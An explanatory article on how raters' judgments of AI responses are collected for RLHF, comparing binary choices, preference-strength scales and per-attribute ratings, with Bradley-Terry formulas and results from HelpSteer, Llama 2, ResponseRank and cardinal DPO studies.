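# Binary choice, preference-strength scales and per-attribute ratings as ways of asking raters to judge AI responses

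## What raters are asked and how their answers train a model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn part of their behaviour from people who judge their responses. Developers show these raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers) a prompt with one or more responses and ask for a judgment. The developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which gives a response a numerical score, and then adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

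Developers disagree about what to ask raters. A rater can pick the better of two responses, pick the better one and say how much better it is, or score each response on separate qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The type of question affects what the reward model learns from, which in turn affects how the assistant behaves.

### From a verdict to an assistant

After its first round of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned version names George W. Bush, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives his dates in office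 and stops.

The classic method for those later stages has three steps. Developers first train the model on questions paired with good answers, until it answers questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect raters' judgments of its responses and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, the assistant generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

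The reward model is usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs one number for a whole response instead of the next word. It has to generalise because the last step needs scores for responses that no rater has read. It can also generalise from the wrong feature. If raters tended to pick the longer response, the reward model may learn to score length, and the assistant will then learn to write longer responses.

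When several raters judge the same responses, somebody has to combine their verdicts, a step that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) includes but shorter accounts leave out. One option is to take the majority, and the other is to keep the percentage who voted each way. Keeping the percentage produces a graded number even though no rater gave one. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they need the same verdicts from raters.

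RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training. Developers can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically, and AI models now make many of the judgments that people once made. According to Lambert, academic work finds that AI judgments perform about as well as human ones, yet leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

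Raters' verdicts are judgments rather than facts about the responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people make them under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable raters may differ. A rater may also reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the pipeline assumes that each rater has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that combining raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They think this is a fair approximation when one response is clearly better, but a much worse one when the question is unfamiliar or depends on values.

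### The formats

The simplest method is a binary choice, in which raters say which of two responses is better. If they can't declare a tie, it is called a forced choice.

A strength label records how much better the rater thinks the chosen response is, for example "slightly better". Developers often collect the choice and the label together on a single scale that runs from one response to the other. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes two common versions. One has five levels, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". The other, from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, has eight levels and no midpoint, so the rater must favor one response. Most developers who collect strength labels discard them and train only on which response won.

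An attribute rating is a score for one response on one named quality. For *HelpSteer*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had raters score responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Raters scored each response independently of any other response to the same prompt. Each level of each attribute had a written definition describing when it applied.

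People in machine learning call nearly all of these scales Likert scales, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, and use the term for any short set of ordered answer levels. Strictly, a Likert scale is a set of related survey questions whose answers the researcher combines, and a single question with ordered answers is a Likert item. The loose usage is now well established, but it obscures whether a score describes one response or a pair. A 4 on NVIDIA's helpfulness scale describes one response, while a 4 on a five-level comparison scale describes how two responses compare.

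### How choices become scores

Raters who make binary choices never write down a score, and yet the reward model has to produce one. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a rater choosing response $i$ over response $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

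$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Adding 100 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

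To train the reward model, developers take each pair that a rater has judged and compute a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The quantity in brackets is the reward gap. The loss is low when the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and it grows as the model more confidently favours the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0, 0.13 when the gap is 2 in the right direction, and 2.13 when it is 2 in the wrong direction. Widening a gap that is already large and correct lowers the loss very little (going from 2 to 4 reduces it by about 0.11), so training mainly affects how the model scores pairs that it still ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

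*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) equates this procedure with logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the resulting score as an absolute measure of quality. A score of 3.2, for example, is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses.

The gap between two scores reflects how often raters choose one response over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the training as adjusting the model's win probabilities until they match the rates at which people chose each response. If raters choose one kind of response over another 75% of the time, the best-fitting gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. At 95%, it is about 2.9. If two copies of an answer are identical except for a typo in one, nearly every rater will choose the clean copy, so the best-fitting gap is large even if all of them consider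 the difference trivial.

### Ordered levels and equal steps

Raters give strength labels and attribute ratings as numbers, or as words that developers turn into numbers. Whether arithmetic on these numbers is valid depends on what kind of scale they form.

The levels of an ordered scale have only a ranking, so a 4 is above a 3, but not necessarily by as much as a 3 is above a 2. On a scale with equal steps, such as degrees on a thermometer, those distances are the same. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that one could relabel the levels 1 to 5 of an ordered scale as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information.

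The relabelling can change which response has the higher average. Suppose two raters both give response A a 3, while response B gets a 1 from one and a 4 from the other. A's average is 3 and B's is 2.5, so A is ahead. Under the new labels, A's average is 7 and B's is 8.5, so B is ahead, even though neither rater has changed a judgment. The first average gave the right winner only if the steps between ratings were equal, and the ratings alone can't show whether they were.

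Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, say that the assumption that steps on a rating scale are equal is impossible to verify, because it concerns how each rater perceives the distance between levels. In a survey they cite, 31 of 38 papers on text generation that used Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one of those gave a reason for doing so.

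A short scale also forces raters to round, which would be a problem even if its steps were equal. If a rater values one response at 3.1 and another at 3.9 and rounds both up to 4, a real preference is recorded as a tie. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that averages of such rounded ratings can put two systems in the wrong order if the systems are close in quality.

How much the spacing between rating levels matters depends on the training method. A regression reward model learns to predict the ratings themselves, usually by minimizing the squared difference between prediction and rating, so it treats the gap between 0 and 1 as equal to the gap between 3 and 4. Preference-strength labels have the same problem if a developer converts them into margins, which require a larger score gap for stronger preferences. Binary choices avoid this problem because they have no spacing between levels. The Bradley-Terry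 model infers distances between scores from binary choices, but those distances depend on an assumption about how scores turn into choices, which can also be wrong.

### One item in all three formats

The guidelines that NVIDIA gave its raters include a worked item. The prompt is a short passage about blue light, followed by a request to summarise it in two sentences. The passage explains that blue light occurs naturally in light, including sunlight, that it has a short wavelength, that doctors associate short wavelengths with a greater risk of eye damage, and that computer and television screens give off more of it than other electronics because they commonly use liquid crystal displays. The guidelines then show three responses with the scores that raters should take as a model:

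| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: copies the first sentence of the passage and stops | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: two sentences, close to the passage's own wording | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3: two sentences, more freely reworded | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Only these scores come from NVIDIA. The choices and strength labels below are illustrations, not published data.

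If a rater making binary choices prefers response 2 both times, the dataset records "2 beats 1" and "2 beats 3". The Bradley-Terry loss applies to both in the same way, although response 1 doesn't attempt a summary and responses 2 and 3 are both adequate ones. A single choice on each pair can't reveal this difference, but choices from many raters would, since they would presumably agree about response 1 and split over response 3.

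With strength labels, the same rater might mark response 2 "much better" than response 1 and "slightly better" than response 3. The labels distinguish the two cases immediately, but they rely on one person's judgment and don't show what makes response 2 better.

Response 1 is rated perfectly coherent but fails on helpfulness and correctness. Its one sentence is true to the passage, but NVIDIA's definition of correctness also requires a response to cover everything the prompt asked for. Responses 2 and 3 differ only in complexity, where they score 3 and 2 respectively. Complexity runs from simple to expert language, so a higher score is not necessarily better. Both responses score 4 on helpfulness, so a regression reward model would learn to give them the same helpfulness score. A developer who wanted a winner would have to decide separately how much to value complexity.

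Written definitions reduce the room for judgment but leave some, even in a model answer. The tie, for example, is open to dispute. Response 3 links eye damage especially to *prolonged* exposure, which the passage never mentions, and the definition of a 4 on correctness rules out invented information. A rater comparing the two responses side by side might notice the addition and choose response 2. Another might choose response 3 because it reads less like a copy. Response 2's complexity score of 3 is also odd. It means that an average adult outside the field could not have written the text, but most of the text comes almost word for word from a passage for general readers.

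### Liking and checking

Introspection means reporting one's own liking or certainty, as when a rater picks response 3 because it reads better to them. Assessment means checking a response against a stated standard, as when a rater marks response 1 down for leaving out most of the passage. Any of the formats can be used for either, depending on the instructions.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested a closely related contrast on hate speech. They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and its agreement beyond chance was 0.20, where 1 is perfect. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and its agreement was 0.78. The third group answered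 the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and its agreement was 0.15. The detailed guidelines seem to explain the gain, since asking people to apply a standard did little without them.

There are three main positions on which format to use. Defenders of binary choice would ask raters only which response is better, and use the reward model to estimate by how much. Others would also ask raters how much better it is, as Meta did with a four-level scale for its Llama 2 chat models. A third group would have raters score each quality of a response separately, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer, so that developers can see what made the response helpful.

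## The case for asking only which response is better

A rater making a binary choice doesn't need to know what a score of 3 means. Suppose a strict rater would score two responses 1 and 2, and a lenient rater would score them 3 and 4. Their scores differ, but both would choose the second response.

People find it far easier to state a preference than to give a calibrated score, according to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. *From Approximation to Emergence* also describes comparisons as often more reliable. Both works assume this without testing it.

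A binary choice also produces a single overall verdict. If one response is more accurate and the other is easier to read, the rater decides which matters more for this prompt, and the developer doesn't need a formula for combining the two qualities.

Meta used comparisons for Llama 2 mainly to make the prompts as varied as possible. Its raters wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses, and Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way. Quick judgments presumably left more of the budget for new prompts. This is a reason to prefer comparisons to ratings, but not a reason to leave out strength labels, which Meta collected from the same raters. Meta used the labels to set margins in the reward model's training loss for Llama 2, but dropped the margin for Llama 3.

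### Strength from choice frequencies

The obvious objection is that a binary choice discards how much better the winner was. Defenders reply that developers can work this out from how often raters choose each response. If a share $p$ of raters choose response $i$ over response $j$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the reward gap as

$$r_i - r_j = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When 73% of raters choose one response over another, its lead is about 1, roughly a third of the 2.9 at 95%, although no rater reported how strong their preference was. Leads also add up. If 73% of raters choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, then A leads C by 2, and the model predicts that 88% would choose A over C. A developer could check that prediction by asking raters to compare A with C.

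*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives conditions under which binary choices can measure how much better one response is than another. The conditions are that each response has a true value, that each rater perceives this value with a personal bias and chooses the response that looks better, and that the difference between a rater's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. Bias then often reverses a small difference in true value but rarely a large one, so the size of the difference can be inferred from how often raters choose each response.

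The logistic distribution is partly a convenience. Using a normal distribution instead gives an older model, developed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The two models differ most for pairs in which raters strongly favor one response. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap when raters prefer one response 99% of the time is 4.6 times the gap when they prefer it 73% of the time, compared with 3.8 times in Thurstone's model.

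The assumption of equal spread matters more, and when it fails, the estimated gap can be too large or too small. A trivial difference such as a typo gets a large gap because a rater's biases about two otherwise identical responses almost cancel out, so the typo decides nearly every choice. If half the raters strongly prefer a detailed answer and the other half strongly prefer a short one, the estimated gap is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared.

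Splits like this are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer, and MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair. Raters had significant preferences for opposite responses in 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs. The researchers examined a sample of disagreements by hand and attributed most to taste or ambiguous prompts. Verbosity played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements and 38% of the MultiPref ones, while errors in the responses played a part in 24% and 14%. Choice frequencies therefore measure how consistently a group of raters favours one response, which may not match how strongly each rater feels.

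### One judgment per pair

Estimating frequencies also requires repeated judgments of the same pair. Even if 100 raters judged a pair and 73 chose A, the estimated gap of 1 would have a sampling error of about 0.4 in either direction. Developers usually collect only one or a few judgments per pair. With a single judgment, the observed frequency is 0% or 100%, and the formula gives an infinite gap.

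Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on people's comparisons of their answers. It had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In reward-model training, $N$ responses typically appear in $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$.

The reward model avoids this problem by pooling similar pairs. Suppose responses with an invented source lose 95% of their comparisons, and responses with a stiff opening lose 60%. A model that can recognise both features will learn a reward gap of about 2.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second, even if no two raters judged the same pair. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the choice probabilities in this way as the data grow, if the true reward varies smoothly with the features the network uses.

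Raters' choices may not fit any Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, on a standard measure of distance between probabilities. That model can still predict the choices poorly. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

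Simulations suggest that pooling choices across pairs recovers a fair amount of information about preference strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) generated choices from a known scoring function and trained a Bradley-Terry model on 50 of them. The sizes of the model's estimated gaps correlated at about 0.5 with the true sizes. This held even when the simulated rater always chose the better item. Repeating a comparison would then never have changed the result, so the strength information came entirely from fitting one function to many different pairs.

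The results with human raters are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on majority verdicts and measured the probability the models gave, in new pairs, to whichever response they favoured. On MultiPref, this probability averaged 0.79 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.66 when most of them had declared a tie. It can't fall below 0.5 by definition, so part of the excess over 0.5 for ties is noise. The models distinguished ties from clear wins, but they did much worse on disputed pairs, favouring one response about as strongly as when raters agreed.

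Training on every rater's verdict instead of the majority's made the model less confident overall but didn't solve this. Replacing choices with ratings didn't solve it either. A regression reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses when raters agreed, and 1.34 points when they had strong opposite preferences.

Sun and colleagues argue that developers may not need to know how strongly raters prefer a response. A reward model used to pick the best of several responses only has to rank them correctly, so stretching its scale doesn't change the pick. Reinforcement learning, however, raises the average score of the assistant's responses, which depends on the spacing between scores. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic,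 where knowing the order of the three outcomes isn't enough to decide.

### Strength from other signals

Developers can also look for signs of preference strength in data collected with the choice. Decision time might be one, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Raw times are misleading, though, because some raters are slow and some texts are long. ResponseRank, the training method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, compares times only within matched groups, such as one rater's judgments of texts of similar length.

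Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds a dummy item at the bottom with a score fixed at 0. It then trains the reward model to reproduce this ranking. For a group with one fast choice, whose reward gap is $s_1$, and one slow choice, whose reward gap is $s_2$, training tries to maximise

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

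The first factor is the probability that the fast choice ranks first among the three items, and the second is the probability that the slow choice ranks above the dummy. If the fast choice has a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1, the product is 0.49. If the gaps are swapped, the product is 0.22, even though the model predicts both choices correctly in either case. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. The formula uses only the order of the response times, so it doesn't require assuming that a 10-second decision reflects a preference twice as strong as a 20-second one.

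Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, which records how long each rater took and whether they called their preference clear or slight. They trained on one randomly selected verdict per pair, as in ordinary data collection, and tried several signals of preference strength. The table shows average scores over 30 training runs on RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on prompts from outside the training data.

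| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Rater's own label, clear or slight | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Response time was no more useful than a random ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because MultiPref's recorded times include the time raters spent answering further questions and justifying their choices. The raters' own strength labels raised the score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The test may understate how useful the labels are, since a third of the comparisons were not paired with one that had a different label and so provided no information about strength.

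Agreement gave a clear gain of 3 points and matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, but it didn't save labour, because measuring it took four verdicts per pair instead of one. The agreement score also included preference strength, counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight preference as 0.5, although changing the second weight to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried using agreement to set the probability that the Bradley-Terry model should predict, but this gained only 0.5 points, again within the range of chance. Agreement helped much more when the model had to rank the comparisons by it.

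An older approach estimates preference strength from binary choices alone. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons, in a different order each time. They measured the strength of each preference as the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, averaged across the ten models. A pair in which one response refused to give out a singer's home address and the other supplied it had a strength of 9.16. A pair in which both responses asked what kind of running programme the user wanted had a strength of 0.003. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher.

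To check whether these negative values indicated mistakes, Wang, Zheng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge a separate set of pairs. Its choice matched the original rater's on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reversing the labels on the fifth of the training data with the lowest strength produced a better reward model, as did using the strengths as margins. But a model trained only on the tenth with the highest strength quickly learned superficial patterns.

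This is good evidence that the ensemble could find mislabelled pairs, but weaker evidence about preference strength, because GPT-4 judged only which response was better, not by how much. The ten models also learned from the same choices, so they probably share many errors.

### What a choice leaves out

A binary choice doesn't show whether either response is any good. The better of two wrong answers wins its comparison just as a correct answer would. Meta dealt with this in its safety data by also asking raters whether the responses were safe. Raters judged both responses unsafe in 35% of those comparisons.

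A binary choice doesn't show why a response won. If a response is both longer and more accurate than its rival, the reward model can't learn from that pair which quality the rater valued. It can learn this from many varied pairs, but only if length and accuracy don't always go together. Critics of binary choice argue that comparisons can't settle trade-offs between qualities at all.

A third limitation is that scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gaps between scores for that prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two responses to a hard question 0 and 1, and two responses to an easy question 2 and 3. Adding 10 to both scores for the hard question doesn't affect the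 loss, but a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses overall, perhaps to build a training set, would now keep both answers to the hard question instead of both answers to the easy one. A regression reward model's scores can't shift this way without affecting its loss, which increases if the average score for a prompt moves away from the average rating.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured this drawback. They trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings, with four responses to each prompt. Some models learned both the differences between responses and the average rating for each prompt, while others learned only the differences. Each model then selected the top 30% of responses from a pool covering many new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the models that had learned the averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher on the 0 to 4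 scale, though they were slightly less accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%).

Reward models trained on choices can still learn something useful about differences between prompts, even though the loss doesn't require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models, three of them trained on choices, and subtracted each model's average score for a prompt from its scores for that prompt's responses. This leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. All six then selected responses that were 0.07 to 0.33 points worse, with the largest drop for a model trained on choices.

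Sun and colleagues propose having raters compare responses to different prompts, which would put the scores for those prompts on a common scale. A rater might then have to decide whether a poem answers its prompt better than a piece of code answers another. That is closer to rating each response against a general standard, which binary choice was supposed to avoid.

### Forced choice and ties

Developers who use comparisons also have to decide whether raters may declare a tie. NVIDIA didn't allow ties when it added comparisons to HelpSteer2. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that they wanted to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look more closely at small differences. Raters chose among six levels, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. They could decline to choose only by marking "Neither response is valid",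 for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

The results give this policy some support. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Some of this consistency may be chance, because if three indifferent raters each picked a "slightly better" option at random, all three would agree a quarter of the time. NVIDIA sent some pairs to four or five raters and kept the three most similar verdicts, which makes chance agreement more likely.

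Forcing a choice didn't eliminate ties from the data. In 22% of the pairs, the raters' verdicts averaged roughly zero, for example when two slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. NVIDIA left these pairs out of training because they might add noise. Meta also forced a choice for Llama 2, but its lowest strength label was "negligibly better / unsure", which let raters say they had no real preference. Meta's helpfulness reward model correctly predicted about 55% of those verdicts, little better than chance.

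MultiPref lets raters declare a tie, and they did so in 26% of their judgments of the pairs that Kaufmann and colleagues used. ResponseRank and the ordinary Bradley-Terry training it is compared with both discard ties, although a tie is direct evidence that the reward gap is small. A developer could use ties by training the reward model to give each response in a tied pair a probability of one half of being preferred.

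The case for forcing a choice is strongest when several raters judge each pair, because indifferent raters will tend to split and the estimated gap in quality will be close to zero. With only one rater, a forced choice between equally good responses is recorded as a win, indistinguishable from a real preference.

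## The case for asking how much better

Suppose a rater rejects one answer because it contains a dangerous medical error, and rejects another because it has a spelling mistake. A dataset of binary choices records both judgments the same way, as one win for the competing answer. Defenders of strength labels want the data to show the difference after a single judgment, because a developer who can't see it may train the assistant to fix the wrong thing.

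### The four levels of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known preference-strength scale. Each rater wrote a prompt and saw two responses. To make the responses vary, Meta generated them with different versions of the chat model and different amounts of randomness in word choice. The rater picked one using Meta's criteria, then marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

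Meta collected judgments of helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines, because the two can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb might be helpful but are unsafe. A label of "significantly better" therefore referred to either helpfulness or safety, not to a response's overall merit.

Meta's preference-strength labels showed a trend that forced binary choices alone would have hidden. Meta gathered its comparisons in 14 batches, generating responses with improved versions of the chat model over time. In later batches, "negligibly better / unsure" became much more common and "significantly better" became rarer. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the better models, which often gave raters two good responses to choose between.

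Some evidence also suggests that raters didn't assign the labels arbitrarily. Meta trained one version of its helpfulness reward model on the choices alone and tested it on new pairs. It predicted the rater's choice for 79.1% of the pairs marked "significantly better", 66.9% of those marked "better", 59.8% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.5% of the rest. Its accuracy would not have risen so consistently with labels it wasn't trained on unless they reflected real differences between the responses.

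Other developers have used similar scales before and since. *RewardBench* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of reward models, cites Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants as an example of recording the size of a preference. Apple later used the same four levels as Meta. Meta's raters used seven levels, with "about the same" in the middle, to compare finished Llama 2 models with their rivals, but Meta reported only the wins, ties and losses.

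NVIDIA kept its six-level scale for a larger dataset of 40,476 pairs, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five raters judged each pair, recording "much better" as 3 and "slightly better" as 1, with a minus sign if they preferred the first response. They also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. NVIDIA combined the scores as it had for HelpSteer2.

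These raters came from two companies. Scale AI's raters, who judged general, scientific and coding prompts, most often gave labels near "better" for one response or the other, while Translated's raters, who judged prompts in other languages, gave labels near zero. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the responses closer in quality. If training is the cause, the same words meant different things to the two groups, which is a problem for any method that turns each word into a fixed number.

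### Why wins can't settle a trade-off

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the most developed argument for collecting preference strength. The argument starts from the fact that a single set of parameters produces all of an assistant's responses, so a change that improves one kind of answer can worsen another.

They checked that this happens in practice by tracking 100 held-out comparisons through a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The average loss fell as expected, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training had improved results on some prompts at the expense of others, and nothing in the data indicated which of these trades were worthwhile.

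The main example has three prompts and two models. Model A avoids a serious medical error on the first prompt, while model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 points and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A is ahead by 99.6 points.

Whitfill and Slocum turn this into a proof that no training method using only wins can always find the best available model. The proof needs just two models and two prompts:

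1. Model A gives the better response to prompt 1, and model B gives the better response to prompt 2.
2. One developer cares more about prompt 1 and so prefers model A overall. Another cares more about prompt 2 and prefers model B.
3. Both developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, so their comparison data are identical.
4. A training method that sees identical data must pick the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

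Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two developers would keep giving the same answers. A more sophisticated algorithm doesn't help either, because it would have the same data.

To settle the trade, a developer needs to know the size of each improvement on a scale that is the same for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum show that, under standard assumptions about rational preferences, one can write the value of a model $\pi$ as

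$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the value of that response. Adding 10 to the value of every response to one prompt raises every model's total by 10, so it doesn't change which model is best. Comparisons leave such constants undetermined, but that does no harm here. However, a gap of 1 on one prompt must be worth as much as a gap of 1 on another.

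A four-level scale doesn't guarantee this. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary Likert scales because a 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a 1 out of 5, and their proof applies almost unchanged to strength labels. Suppose both developers would mark model A's win and model B's win as "significantly better", because A avoids a dangerous error and B answers a question that A ignores. They could still disagree about which win matters more, and their data would be identical. Strength labels do resolve the original example, since one "significantly better" can outweigh two "slightly better", but only after someone decides how many slight improvements a significant one is worth.

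### Asking raters for a price

To get amounts instead of levels, Whitfill and Slocum asked each rater to rank two responses and then enter the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay. It is useful because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, if the value of a dollar stays constant over the range in question, which the paper assumes.

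The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a review of experiments in which people gave broadly similar answers whether the payments were hypothetical or real. They also tried a version without money, in which raters gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and valued the others relative to it. The final dataset includes both kinds of answer.

Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs drawn from Anthropic's data and from Chatbot Arena. They said giving an amount made each judgment take about 6% to 10% longer. Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. This prevents a rater who enters large sums from dominating, but it assumes that raters cared equally, on average, about the pairs they saw. In a small set that several people judged,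 the "congruence" between raters was about 67%. Whitfill and Slocum don't say whether this means agreement on the winners or on the amounts.

Two pairs from the dataset show what the amounts can capture. One prompt asked for common data structures. The preferred response listed and explained several, the other was only a spreadsheet error message, "#NAME?", and the amount was 6.34. Another prompt asked what people mean by "nuclear family". Both responses explained it, one a little more formally and informatively than the other, and the amount was 0.13.

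The training method needs little modification. In place of the Bradley-Terry loss, Whitfill and Slocum use the squared difference between the reward gap and the stated amount $w$:

$$\text{loss} = (r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - w)^2$$

They prove that a reward model trained this way on enough data leads to the best available model, provided the amounts are correct. They also derive a version of DPO from the same loss, called cardinal DPO, and compare it with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

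The experiment closest to their argument used two models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, raters chose the better response and gave an amount for how much better it was. They also said which model they preferred overall. Each training method then picked a mixture of the two models, which counted as correct if it gave more weight to the model preferred overall. In this setup, ordinary DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, while cardinal DPO favours the one with the larger total amount.

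Cardinal DPO, which adds up amounts of preference, was correct in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO, which counts wins. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was correct 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. (These add up to more than 100% because either answer counted as correct when the rater had no overall preference.)

There are two reasons to discount this result somewhat. Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect. They also don't make clear whether the same person gave the amounts and the overall verdict. If so, that person could have added up the amounts before giving the verdict.

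The second experiment replaced raters with an existing reward model. Ordinary DPO learned only which response this model scored higher, while cardinal DPO also learned the exact gap between the scores. The assistant trained with cardinal DPO reached an average reward about 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the ordinary DPO assistant did after 14,000. But the gaps contained no human error, and the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. The improvement is therefore probably an upper limit on the benefit of strength labels from human raters.

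The third experiment used the real amounts and ordinary chatbot training. Most measures in the table are the percentage of held-out pairs in which the trained model ranked the preferred response higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO (%) | Cardinal DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1 | 51.6 |
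| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Pairs weighted by Claude's view of importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pairs differing in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs differing in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8 | 5.9 |

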